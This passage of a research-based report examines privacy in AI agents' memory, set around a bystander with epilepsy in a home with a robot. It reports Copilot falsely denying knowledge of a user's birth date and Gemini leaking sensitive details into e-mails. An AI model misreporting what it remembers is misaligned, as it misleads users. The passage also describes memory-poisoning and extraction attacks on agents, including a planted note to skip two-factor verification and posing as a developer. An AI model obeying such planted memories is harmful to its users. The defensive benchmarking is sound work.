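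Forty-eight hours may be too short to test fairly whether the companies ever erase the data, since OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days. But it is long enough to test whether the assistant stops using the data, which a person who has pressed "delete" will expect to happen at once. Several people in a house may share an account, so the next question could come from someone other than the person who deleted the data.

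An assistant's account of its own memory is also unreliable. In one exchange, Copilot denied knowing a user's birth date when asked directly and then gave the date in reply to a different request.

#### E-mails to other people

In most of these tests, only the account holder received the details. To find out whether the details could reach anyone else, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini write and send e-mails, which none of the other four would do without help. They counted a detail as leaked only if it appeared in the e-mail and nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. Gemini leaked details at a rate of 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. These included a home address, a mother's maiden name and treatment after a miscarriage. Only about 10% of the identifiers leaked.

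The researchers designed the requests to draw information out, and had used pasted documents that encouraged Gemini to remember more, so the rate for everyday e-mails is probably much lower. Even so, Gemini's safeguards didn't stop the kind of leak that would reveal Marta's diagnosis to her employer.

The audit used only two invented people, and the companies change these products often. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during the study. Nobody outside the companies can tell where the hidden details were stored. They could have been in a second memory store or in copies of chats that the company hadn't yet erased.

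### When a court wants the archive

All the controls so far assume that the company running the store is free to follow its own rules, but a court can override those rules. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained an unusual amount of evidence of copyright infringement.

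The order suspended OpenAI's practice of erasing deleted chats within 30 days. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) explains that it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT but not Enterprise. If someone deleted a conversation about a diagnosis that summer, OpenAI still had to keep it because of a dispute about newspaper articles, and the product gave the user no other way to erase it. OpenAI called the order an "overreach" and appealed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

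The two sides eventually reached an agreement, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the judge approved on 9 October 2025. It ended the general duty as of 26 September but required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside. MLex reported that this didn't apply to data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and that OpenAI would continue to save outputs from certain accounts.

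Later that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the remaining data, from April to September 2025, and only to meet legal obligations. It also said it would not give this data to the Times or the court "at this time". When the two sides later disputed handing chats over to the newspaper, a Times spokesperson said, according to TechRepublic, that no user's privacy was at risk because the court had ordered anonymised samples under a protective order.

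As far as is known, the preservation order did not make those deleted chats public. Access control limited the damage, but the company could no longer offer users the stronger protection of having no copy. If the home robot had discarded Marta's remark before storing it, an unrelated lawsuit could not have caused it to be preserved.

### Correcting the rules later

Defenders of storage can admit these failures but reply that release rules can be fixed. If the robot tells the relative about Marta, the owner can forbid it to discuss guests' health, and the new rule will apply to everything already stored, starting with the next request. Progress since CIMemories supports this reply. A company that cut its model's violation rate from 26% to 5% would make old records safer as well as new ones.

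Storing information also keeps it available to people who should have it. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' test, about seven facts belonged in each message, including symptoms in a message to an emergency room and income in one to a loan officer. An agent that had refused to record health and financial details would have leaked none of them, but it would not have helped with either message.

However, a correction comes after the first leak, and only if someone recognises the leak as a mistake. Microsoft reviewed Hagenah's findings for a month and concluded there was nothing to fix. In a household, the evidence is harder to find. The owner may not read every message closely, and a check for exact words will miss most paraphrases. Marta would notice that her employer had started treating her differently, but might never connect it with a robot in someone else's kitchen.

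## What do tests on the same memory system show?

The failure rates for filters and for access controls come from different products, models and test data, so they are weak evidence of which approach works better. A fairer test would keep the same memory system and vary only the stage at which the control acts. Few researchers have done this, and HEAMS comes closest.

### One memory system, two rules

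Goel and colleagues published HEAMS in November 2026 together with MilaMem, a prototype memory system that saves each input verbatim in both a searchable store and a raw log. Most of them work at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, funded the project.

A separate software layer around MilaMem can apply a storage rule, which filters entries before they are stored, a release rule, which controls access at retrieval, or both. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each rule in plain English and allows or blocks entries. Because the layer sits outside MilaMem, an entry blocked before storage should reach neither the store nor the raw log.

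To test the storage rule, the team wrote 96 one-sentence facts, eight in each of twelve categories such as health, finance, pets and travel. They also wrote twelve user policies, each forbidding one category, and ran every fact under all twelve, so each fact was forbidden under one policy and permitted under the other eleven. The software then searched the memory for each fact, using the fact's own wording.

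| Storage test | No rule | Storage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden facts found again | At most 100% | At most 15.63% |
| Permitted facts found again | 100% | 84.47% |

The figures for forbidden facts are upper limits because the published records also count a fact as a failure if the rule let it in but the search didn't find it. With the rule on, there were 15 such failures among the 96 forbidden facts.

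The rule correctly dropped 81 forbidden facts but wrongly dropped 164 permitted ones, so two thirds of what it dropped should have been kept. Nearly all of the wrongly dropped facts concerned topics that look sensitive. Even when the policy permitted them, the rule dropped 62 of 88 entries about government ID and 44 of 88 about health, but none about pets, travel, work, education or preferences. GPT-4o-mini apparently followed a general idea of what is private instead of the user's instruction. If an owner told the robot not to remember anything about money, it might also drop a penicillin allergy.

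The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and a stronger model would probably follow the instructions better. But the test sentences were easier to classify than kitchen conversation, because each contained a single fact and the team had removed sentences that mixed categories.

### A release rule compared with no memory

The team tested the release rule on 729 writing tasks, made up of 500 e-mails and 229 chat messages. Each task came with personal details, some suitable for the recipient and some not. Under the rule, GPT-4o-mini was to pass on a sensitive memory only if the task clearly needed it and the recipient should have it, and to withhold it when unsure. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each finished message was helpful and whether it leaked anything.

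The same test included an agent with no memory at all, which is the most extreme way of refusing to record.

| Writing test | Tasks with a leak (%) | Helpful answers (%) | Helpful and leak-free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.88 | 33.88 | 33.20 |
| MilaMem, no rule | 57.61 | 74.90 | 30.86 |
| MilaMem, release rule | 31.82 | 70.10 | 45.95 |

The release rule nearly halved the share of tasks with a leak and made the agent only slightly less helpful. Without the rule, MilaMem produced fewer messages that were both helpful and leak-free than the agent with no memory. The same was true of the four other memory systems tested, none of which had a release rule.

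In the last column, a leaky message counts as no worse than an unhelpful one, and on that measure the release rule looks clearly better than having no memory. The agent with the release rule was helpful in 264 more tasks than the agent with no memory, and it leaked in 211 more. By that count, the rule is the better choice only if one leak does less harm than about 1.25 helpful messages do good. That may be true of a leaked hotel preference, but if the robot tells an employer about Marta's epilepsy, no number of well-informed e-mails to her colleagues is likely to make up for it.

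The balance also varied by subject. In healthcare tasks, the agent with the release rule wrote helpful, leak-free messages 56% of the time, compared with 40% for the agent with no memory. The agent with no memory did better in finance tasks (58% to 47%) and in messages among friends (30% to 25%), where the agent with the release rule still leaked something in more than half of the tasks. Finance and friendship had only about 70 tasks each, so these differences are uncertain, but one would expect written rules to work badly among friends.

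Few designers would limit themselves to storing everything or storing nothing. A storage rule that dropped only the most sensitive details might work better than either, but Goel and colleagues didn't test their storage rule on the writing tasks. They also took the labels for proper and improper sharing from a synthetic dataset without checking them, and they haven't compared the judging model's assessments with people's.

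### Why the two scores can't be ranked

Measured by detail, the release rule's leak rate in the writing test was 16.67%, almost the same as the 15.63% from the storage test. The writing test's higher figure, 31.82%, counts whole messages, each with two or three unsuitable details on average that could slip in. Comparing it with the storage figure, which counts single facts, therefore doesn't show that the storage rule is twice as good.

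That similarity doesn't mean the two rules are equally good, because the storage rule only required recognising the topic of a sentence, while the release rule required judging what a task needed and what its recipient should know. A failure in the storage test also meant only that a forbidden fact was still in memory, where it might never reach anyone, while a failure in the writing test meant that one had appeared in a message addressed to another person.

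### Both rules against the same attacks

Only one test applied both rules to the same material, and it was about security. An attacker can plant a false fact or a harmful instruction in an agent's memory, such as a note saying the user wants to skip two-factor verification. MPBench, an existing set of these attacks included in HEAMS, measures how often a planted memory influences the agent's later answers.

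Goel and colleagues used 360 attacks and put the planted entries straight into memory, except where the storage rule blocked them.

| Rules in use | Attacks resisted (%) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.00 | 216 |
| Storage rule | 85.00 | 54 |
| Release rule | 82.22 | 64 |
| Both | 88.61 | 41 |

The storage rule stopped ten more attacks than the release rule. The team ran each version only once, so a gap that small is no reason to prefer either rule. Each rule helped a great deal on its own, and using them together helped a little more.

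Two independent rules should have done much better as a pair. The expected result follows from the other rows:

1. With no rules, 216 attacks succeeded.
2. With the storage rule, 54 succeeded, which is 25% of 216.
3. With the release rule, 64 succeeded, which is 29.6% of 216.
4. If the rules failed independently, 29.6% of the 54 attacks that got past the storage rule would also get past the release rule. That is 16 attacks, for a resistance of 95.6%.

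In fact, 41 attacks succeeded, about two and a half times the expected 16. Part of the gap is because some kinds of attack were harder for both rules to stop. Calculating the expected number separately for each of MPBench's six kinds of attack raises the total from 16 to about 20.

One kind of attack, called "skill", accounts for 19 of the 41 successes. With the storage rule alone, 19 skill attacks also succeeded, so adding the release rule did not reduce their number. The test's design may explain this, because the question to the agent in a skill attack repeats the planted instruction, so the agent reads it even if the rules have blocked the memory. Even without the skill attacks, 22 attacks got past both rules, when about 11 were expected.

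The remaining gap means that the two rules tend to miss the same attacks, as expected when GPT-4o-mini applies both to the same text with similar instructions. The same could happen with private information, though HEAMS didn't test this. A model that misses the family's phrase "her turns" when Marta is in the kitchen will probably miss it again when a relative asks about her. A second check that relies on different evidence, such as Liu's record of who was in the room, would be less likely to fail on the same item.

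The attack test also included no harmless memories, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored very well, and the results don't show how much useful memory either rule would block. The team developed both rules using examples from the benchmark, so they might do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

Another reason the results may not carry over to privacy is that the request matters more there. An instruction to unlock the door for anyone is dangerous whoever is asking, so considering the request adds little to a release rule. But whether to mention a penicillin allergy depends almost entirely on the request, so a release rule should have a larger advantage in such cases.

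### When a second check adds nothing

Adding a second filter may make an agent slightly less accurate. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a filter before storage with a filter at retrieval, both meant to keep wrong information out of the agent's answers. With no filter, the agent answered 12.5% of questions correctly. The retrieval filter raised that to 93.8% and the storage filter to 100%. With both, the score was 93.8% because the retrieval filter sometimes rejected correct facts from a store that was already clean. Results with the retrieval filter varied by about six points between runs, so the loss may be mostly noise. The study also concerns accuracy, and accurate records can still contain sensitive information.

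A check at retrieval can be very reliable if it requires no judgement. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes two runs of Mem0, a widely used memory system, on identical data that included 81 expired records. Mem0's built-in filter kept all 81 from reaching the agent. With the filter off, they all reached the agent, which took an unsafe action in 42.1% of trials. A defence in the prompt reduced this only to 36.0%.

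The filter worked perfectly because it only had to check whether a record had expired. A home robot could use the same kind of check to enforce a rule such as "guests' remarks expire at midnight". But leaving expired records in storage has a weakness, since changing one setting in the experiment made them all available again.

### Storing less or retrieving less

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two approaches, by changing how much the agent writes down and how much it looks up. The researchers, a different team from the one that built MemPrivacy, hid random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in 500 chat histories and presented them as the users' private session tokens. They then played an attacker who could question the agent but couldn't open its memory. The attacker asked for the code directly, asked what the agent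 remembered about the user, or pretended to be a developer who needed a copy of the memory.

The agent stored the user's words in full, as a list of key facts, or as a one-sentence summary of each session. The table shows, for two language models, how often the attacker recovered a code and how often the agent correctly answered ordinary questions about the user.

| What the agent stored | Codes recovered, Gemma 3 12B (%) | Questions answered, Gemma 3 12B (%) | Codes recovered, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Questions answered, GPT-4o-mini (%) |
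|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 73 | 57 | 70 | 59 |
| Key facts | 29 | 52 | 28 | 54 |
| One sentence | 27 | 50 | 2 | 52 |

Storing key facts cut the recovery of codes by about 60% and lowered the share of useful answers by about five percentage points. Retrieving fewer items also reduced recovery, but it lowered useful answers much more. When Gemma worked from the full text and retrieved six items per question, it answered 66% of ordinary questions and revealed about 90% of the codes. With one item, it answered 46% and revealed 47% of the codes.

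When the agent stored only key facts, the number of items it retrieved hardly affected recovery, because most of the codes were no longer in memory. On a second set of longer conversations, however, recovery rose from 20% to 34% as the agent retrieved more items.

These results favour acting before storage, but only over a weak form of access control, which limits the number of items without checking who is asking or why. A release rule like the one in HEAMS might have kept the codes from the attacker while still letting the software answer the user's questions.

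The five-point loss in usefulness is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues found a loss of 11 or 12 points when they compared three models on the same 100 histories, but at most two points when they checked individual facts in Gemma's answers on the full set.

A larger problem is that the secret was a random code, so the 60% reduction is evidence about passwords and door codes, not health information. A model listing the key facts about someone is probably less likely to copy out "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" than to write "Marta has epilepsy". A breakdown of Gemma's answers supports this. After the change from full text to key facts, recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 37%, while recall of facts that can be reworded stayed almost level, at 44% and 43%. This suggests that shortening notes would preserve facts the owner wants the robot to remember, but would do little to keep out a diagnosis.

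### Reduced notes with a lock on the details

SP-Mem, a memory system Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, combines both approaches. Before storage, software finds private values, puts vaguer versions in the searchable memory, and moves the exact values to a protected store. The agent may open that store only if the task requires it and the user agrees. MemPrivacy also replaces private values, but its device restores them automatically, without asking the user.

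The replacements remove much of the detail. An income of 8,500 a month becomes "upper-middle income", a full address becomes a city and state, and "Penicillin" becomes "medication allergy". The agent should be able to handle an everyday request, such as a dinner recommendation, with only the reduced notes.

The team tested SP-Mem with 100 invented users and 5,400 requests. At the storage stage, it caught 99.2% of the private values, and 96.5% of the values that it flagged were really private. At the retrieval stage, they counted how often an answer contained an exact private value that it shouldn't have:

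- 0.33% of answers to requests that needed only the user's tastes, compared with 16% when the model received the whole chat history;
- 1.12% of answers to requests that needed private details, where the user had refused permission;
- 1.21% of answers to requests that needed both tastes and private details, where the user had again refused.

SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where the task needed private information, depending on the language model. It then uses the reduced notes, so the user may get a form with blanks or vague entries instead of a leak.

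These figures are much better than most figures for filters on realistic material, and the test conditions explain much of the difference. Language models wrote the dialogues, which had to state every private value that a task required. All the values belonged to types on the team's own list, and many had a fixed format. The scoring also counted only exact values. If SP-Mem told an employer that someone had a "sleep issue" when the stored diagnosis was insomnia, the answer would have passed.

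The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reduced notes from that of the consent step. Wang and colleagues compared the whole system with other memory systems and with versions that lacked part of the searchable memory, but they didn't test the reduced notes without the consent step, or the consent step with unreduced notes. The results still suggest that an agent can usually personalise its answers without exact values. When users refused permission, a judging model rated SP-Mem's answers as good as or better than those of each rival system more than 86% of the time.

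Like MemPrivacy, SP-Mem still records the private values it detects, and it sends consent requests to the owner even when the details are Marta's.

### Deleting afterwards

A third option is to record freely and delete on request, but this works badly in tests on research systems, as it does in commercial assistants. If it worked well, there would be much less need for accurate filters, because a household could delete anything a filter missed as soon as somebody noticed it.

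Goel and colleagues tested 100 requests to forget a fact. They asked about the fact before and after each request and counted a success only if the agent knew it beforehand and no longer revealed it afterwards. The first question is essential because an agent with no memory, which had nothing to forget, also did not reveal the fact when asked the second time in 94 of the 100 cases.

MilaMem did best, with 47 successes. Letta, an established system that edits its own notes, had 19, and the other three had none. Some of those zeros are due to how the team connected the systems to the test. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its ID, but the test didn't use that function. MilaMem did worse on facts about personal life, of which it forgot 36%, than on facts about software projects, of which it forgot 58%.

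Even when MilaMem successfully forgets a fact, it only hides the matching entries from searches. They stay in the raw log, where a court or an intruder could still read them. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out more generally, in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, that an agent that doesn't use a fact may still retain it somewhere in what it learned.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, with 135 deletion requests across 50 long conversations. To pass, a system had to store the information, remove it when asked, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn a similar fact later, and resist attempts to extract what it had removed. Some requests named a single fact, while others covered a whole subject, a period of time, or a conclusion that the user had never stated. None of the six memory systems passed more than two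 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The systems either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

In a smaller experiment with 50 histories, Chen and colleagues looked at one cause, the derived copy. They deleted a planted code from the original text but left the summaries alone. The attacker could still recover the code from a summary in about 20% of cases, almost exactly as often as when they deleted nothing. The other summaries were safe only because the model had left the code out when it wrote them.

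All three methods that also treated the summary brought recovery to zero. They rewrote the summary from the cleaned text, deleted the code from it, or replaced the code with a marker. This is encouraging because derived copies need not survive a deletion if the software tracks them down. But the code is easy to find because every copy contains the string "XQ7-VIOLET-3829". A search for "epilepsy" would miss a summary saying that Marta shouldn't drive.

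## What is owed to people who never agreed to be recorded?

In those deletion tests, every request came from the agent's user. Marta couldn't make one, because she has no account with the robot's manufacturer and nobody has told her that the robot holds an entry about her epilepsy. If the owner tells the robot to be open with the family, it can disclose her diagnosis to people she didn't choose, even when access control at retrieval works as designed.

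When a record concerns only the owner, the owner bears the risk of a leak but also benefits from the memory, and can decide how much risk to accept. Marta bears the risk without the benefit or any say in the matter. Filtering before storage doesn't give her a say either, because the owner and the company choose the filter, but it does leave them less to expose later.

### What European law requires

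The closest thing to official guidance is the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), which the EU's data protection regulators adopted jointly on 13 October. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the statement is preliminary and binds no particular company. Most of its reasoning also applies to other devices that have a camera and a microphone and use an AI service.

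The GDPR applies whenever a device captures, stores or otherwise processes information about an identifiable person. A filter that captures Marta's remark and deletes it two seconds later has therefore processed her data.

The GDPR exempts people who use a device for purely personal or household activities. The EDPB's examples are sharing a photo only with a relative or friend and using glasses for translation in private. The exemption ends when someone posts the recording on a public account or uses the glasses for work, and the regulators want it read narrowly.

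In the 2014 *Ryneš* case, a Czech householder had fixed a camera under his roof that also covered the footpath and the house opposite. The Court of Justice held that filming even partly in public space is not a purely household activity. Recording by a robot that stays in the kitchen probably still counts as a household activity, but recording by one that watches the street through the front window probably does not.

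Hamburg's data protection authority is stricter. It concluded in September 2026 that people may generally not use Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to record anyone beyond close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026). Krempl's *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (2026) reports the authority's view that wearers lose the exemption if they film uninvolved people or let Meta train its AI on the material. An owner who leaves the AI training setting on could therefore take on legal duties towards every guest.

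The exemption covers the owner, not the company. When a provider's AI analyses an image to answer the user's question and other people appear in it, the provider can itself be a controller, the party legally responsible for the data. The EDPB adds that producers and providers cannot transfer their obligations to users. Most of Marta's legal protection therefore comes from the company's obligations. A robot that does everything on the device exposes her to fewer people, but if the company never handles her data and the owner is exempt, she may have nobody to complain to under the GDPR.

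The regulators doubt that companies can rely on bystanders' consent. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the regulators' statement that consent obtained after collection "would not be valid". That rules out storing Marta's remark and asking her permission the first time someone wants it. A company can instead claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the rights of the person recorded. The EDPB leaves this option open for the service the user requested, but considers it particularly hard to justify for AI training, which bystanders would not expect.

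Marta also has the right to see her data, have it erased and object to its use, but she can use these rights only if she knows the data exist. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German campaign group HateAid told Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, that the first hurdle is "Do you know that you are filmed?" The company then has to find Marta among its recordings. If it holds only the voice of an unnamed visitor, she may have to send a sample of her own voice so that the company can find and delete the recorded one.

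Her right to object may also be weaker than first planned. The European Commission's digital omnibus would have given people an unconditional right to object to AI training. Soares reports that the member states' version drops this and relies instead on the GDPR's general right to object, which companies can sometimes override.

Some campaigners want the devices off the market. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court in November to halt sales of Meta's glasses, and a ruling is expected by 24 December 2026. Germany already bans devices that are disguised as everyday objects and intended for secret filming or listening, according to Notebookcheck. HateAid has filed a criminal complaint, arguing that one Ray-Ban model falls under the ban.

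### Consent to audio recording in the United States

The US federal Wiretap Act lets people record a conversation if one party to it consents, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Most states have a similar rule. About a dozen, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations. Lawyers call this "two-party consent", although it also applies to conversations among more than two people.

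In states that require only one party's consent, the owner can consent to recording their own conversation with Marta. But in the kitchen, Marta was talking to a friend while the owner ordered groceries. The owner took no part in that conversation, and nobody in it had agreed to be recorded. If Marta could reasonably expect that no device was listening, saving her words might be unlawful even in these states. A robot that listens all day will constantly pick up conversations like this.

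These laws apply to the act of recording, so strictly limiting later release does not make an unlawful recording lawful. It is less clear how they apply to a buffer that new audio overwrites within seconds. They mostly cover sound, and silent video falls under other rules.

### What bystanders say they want

*Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports a representative survey of Germans aged 16 and over. It found that 76% did not want other people's smart glasses to record them, and 82% thought it important that a clearly visible sign show when a recording is under way. It also found that 43% had used such glasses or would like to. Since 43 and 76 add up to 119, at least 19% had used the glasses or wanted to, but didn't want to be recorded by other people's. Bitkom represents companies that would like to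 sell the devices, which makes the 76% more persuasive.

Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014), in *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, interviewed 31 people in cafés where a researcher was wearing mock augmented reality glasses. Most were indifferent or negative. Participants were interested in being asked before being recorded and in devices that would block recording, and their answers depended partly on what they were doing at the time. O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, surveyed 102 people and found that the need for consent varied with what the headset was doing and with the bystander's relationship to the wearer.

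Most people therefore want to know when they are being recorded, and many want to be able to refuse. Products have concentrated on informing them. Bystanders told Google during its research that a sign of recording would help them most, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*. But a sign leaves the bystander to decide what to do next. In KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, Juston Payne, a product manager for Google's glasses, said that an alert can leave someone thinking "What am I meant to do now?" The report also quotes a privacy lawyer's example of a worker who doesn't want to confront the boss. Marta is in a similar position, because guests don't usually ask their host to unplug a device.

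### Recording lights

A white light on the frame of Meta's glasses shows when the wearer is taking a photo or video. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) describes enlarging the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, making it blink, and disabling capture when something covers it.

Many people don't know what the light means. In a HateAid study that Soares cites, 61% of adults failed to recognise it as a recording signal, and 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid is campaigning against the glasses, but Hamburg's authority also found the light unreliable when it tested the hardware, because its visibility depends on distance, angle and daylight (Rijo 2026, *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*). Germany's Federal Network Agency, however, considers recording recognisable because of the light and therefore sees no ground for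 a ban (Nicolaus 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*).

A wearer could also have the light disabled. SmarterArticles describes a hobbyist who charged $60 to do this while leaving the camera working. Meta has since prepared a software update to detect such changes, according to Biometric Update.

For an agent with a memory, the more serious problem is what the light is meant to signal. On Meta's newer glasses, it stays off when the wearer asks the AI about the surroundings. Meta argues that someone translating a menu doesn't intend to save a picture of the restaurant, and that people would stop noticing a light that was on too often. Both points are reasonable if the device discards the picture afterwards. But if the assistant saves a note about what it saw, it has recorded the scene without any signal to the people in the restaurant. A robot or pendant that listens all day would have its light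 on all day, and people would learn to ignore it, as Meta fears.

The EDPB suggests adding sounds, phone notifications and distinctive designs. Meta has rejected an audible warning as impractical because it would have to be very loud.

### Blurring faces

Redaction protects people who never notice the device. Google's glasses, which go on sale on 10 December 2026, are designed to redact bystanders' faces before the company's Gemini model processes an image. Google also keeps those images out of the user's Gemini history and AI training, Pogorelec reports. This filtering happens before storage and has the advantage of not depending on the wearer. But it applies only when the wearer asks Gemini a question. Faces are not redacted in photos and videos that the wearer saves, according to KSL.

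Pogorelec describes the redaction as a design intention and recommends testing it before letting the glasses into a sensitive room. Meta's experience suggests why such testing is needed. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi, employed by the contractor Sama, labelled footage from Meta's glasses to train its AI. The footage included people undressing and using the bathroom. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," said one worker quoted in Fortune (2026).

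Meta replied that its privacy notice discloses human review and that filters, including face blurring, run before reviewers see anything. *Eyes Wide Open*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the workers disputed the blurring's reliability. Their accounts are good evidence that the blurring sometimes failed, but they don't provide an error rate.

About two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama (Ars Technica, *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex*, 2026). On 31 August, lawyers amended an American class action over the footage to include people who had never owned the glasses (The News International, *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them*, 2026). Footage could reach strangers through the reviewers, and no rule in the wearer's assistant controlled that route.

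Even a small error rate can expose someone in a video. Suppose, for illustration, that software finds and blurs a face in 99% of frames. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so about three will show the face clearly, and one is enough to recognise somebody. If the assistant sends a single still image, the chance of exposure is 1%. Designers can therefore greatly reduce the risk by having the assistant send fewer images. The software could also copy the blur from neighbouring frames, but this won't help with a face it never finds.

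EgoBlur, a tool that Meta researchers released in 2023 for footage from research glasses, obscures faces and vehicle number plates. Even when a face is perfectly blurred, friends can recognise the person from their voice, clothes, gait, companions or location. If the robot's pictures show a blurred woman beside Marta's husband, in the chair where Marta always sits, the blur does little to hide who she is. Blurring also doesn't make a bathroom scene harmless when the account's owner lives alone, because the person shown is probably the owner.

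BystandAR (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) is designed to hide bystanders from the applications on an augmented reality headset. The headset tracks its wearer's gaze and voice, which BystandAR uses to identify the people the wearer is looking at and talking to. It leaves these people, called subjects, visible and hides everyone else before any application receives the image. In a study with 16 participants, it protected 98.14% of bystanders and kept 96.27% of subjects visible.

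Those results are good for polite conversation, but the system protects only visual data, so a hidden person's voice can still reach an application. It also assumes that the wearer's attention is innocent. If a man films a woman while staring at her and making small talk, the software classifies her as a subject and doesn't hide her. Marta would lose her protection as soon as the owner turned from the stove to ask how she was.

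### Keeping only enrolled voices

The most promising method for audio is to keep only the speech of people who have agreed to be recorded. The owner enrols by reading a few sentences aloud. Software turns them into a voice template, a set of numbers that describes how the owner sounds, and compares later speech with it. If the robot doesn't recognise a speaker, it discards what they said, whatever the subject. For example, it can discard "I've had it since I was twelve" without working out what "it" is.

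Products use a simpler, related method. Google's glasses have directional microphones that favour the wearer's voice by default. In Hamburg's tests, Meta's wake phrase worked almost only when the wearer spoke it, which the investigators attributed to the arrangement of the five microphones. That is encouraging, but it measures who can start a request, not how much of a nearby person's conversation the device picks up once the request has begun. The EDPB warns that some glasses can record background conversations.

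Distance from the microphone also helps glasses identify the owner's voice more than it helps robots, because the wearer's mouth is always a few centimetres away. In the kitchen, Marta may be closer to the robot than its owner is. A voice filter also keeps whatever the owner repeats. If the owner says, "Since you were twelve? I had no idea epilepsy could start that young", the filter keeps the sentence because the owner's voice is enrolled, even though it contains nearly everything the filter was supposed to drop.

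### Signals for opting out

*World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing* (Roesner, Molnar and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way for places and people to signal that devices should not record them. A sign or radio signal at a changing room, for example, could carry a rule against recording, and a trusted part of the operating system would enforce it before any application received the images. The rules come with digital certificates so that a prankster can't easily switch off every camera in the street.

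The drawback is that the device has to support the method, and a camera has to detect a printed sign before the device can act on it. Google is researching location-based restrictions instead. Payne told CNN that a wearer might get around them by putting the phone in airplane mode, and that using location data raises its own privacy concerns.

*I-Pic* (Aditya, Sen and colleagues, 2016) lets people choose whether their faces are visible in other people's photographs. Marta's phone would announce by short-range radio that someone nearby has a preference about photographs. When a participating camera takes a picture, the camera and her phone use an encrypted calculation to check whether her face is in it, without revealing their data to each other. If it is and she has opted out, the camera blurs her face. She can allow pictures among friends and refuse them at work. The system doesn't protect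 people who aren't carrying their phones, and it doesn't cover voice recordings.

To leave Marta out, a system using this method has to recognise her, so somebody must store a template of her face even though she asked not to be recorded. I-Pic keeps that template on her own phone, which is about the best place for it. A central register would be much worse, because it would hold the faces of everyone who most wants not to be found, including people hiding from violent partners. The law treats such templates as a sensitive category of data when software uses them to identify people.

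An opt-out list would also require every participating camera to check every face against it, including the faces of people who never joined. Google told CNN that it has no plans to add facial recognition to its glasses, and its app store bans apps from using their cameras to identify faces in real time. These positions protect bystanders, and Google would have to abandon them to support an opt-out based on facial recognition.

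There are two ways for a robot to leave someone out of its recordings without remembering what they sound like. A badge or radio beacon can broadcast "do not record near me" without identifying its wearer, although the robot will then leave out the wearer's companions too. Alternatively, the robot can exclude everyone by default and store templates only of its owner and others who agree. It still has to compare Marta's voice with those templates for a moment, but it doesn't have to store her voice.

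| Method | What it hides | What it leaves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Nothing, since it only warns | Everything | People miss it, or can't object |
| Redacting all faces | Faces | Voice, gait, clothes, companions and place | One missed frame can identify someone |
| BystandAR | The image of anyone the wearer isn't dealing with | Voice and place | The wearer stares at the person on purpose |
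| Keeping enrolled voices | Other people's speech | Images, and anything the owner repeats | People talk at once, or sound alike |
| Signs posted in places | Whatever the rule forbids there | Everything on devices that ignore the sign | The camera hasn't seen the sign yet |
| I-Pic | The faces of people who opted out | Voice, body, companions and place | The person has no phone, or the face is turned away |

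Combining two of these measures covers more than either does alone. A robot that redacted faces and kept only enrolled voices would still have a record that the owner had two guests until ten o'clock, which is all it needs for most purposes.

### Injuries, threats and children

The arguments so far favour a default in which an agent moves nothing about a bystander from the buffer into lasting memory unless that person agrees. The strongest objections come from emergencies, in which the bystander or somebody else might badly want a record.

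Suppose Marta has a seizure in the kitchen. The robot has to notice, call an ambulance, and tell the paramedics when the seizure began and how long it lasted. It can do this with a buffer that it stops overwriting until help arrives. European law allows a company to process data to protect someone's life, including health data if the person is unable to consent. By default, the robot would not have kept Marta's earlier remark about epilepsy unless she had asked it to remember. A medical bracelet would provide that information, though how much such gaps matter is a separate question.

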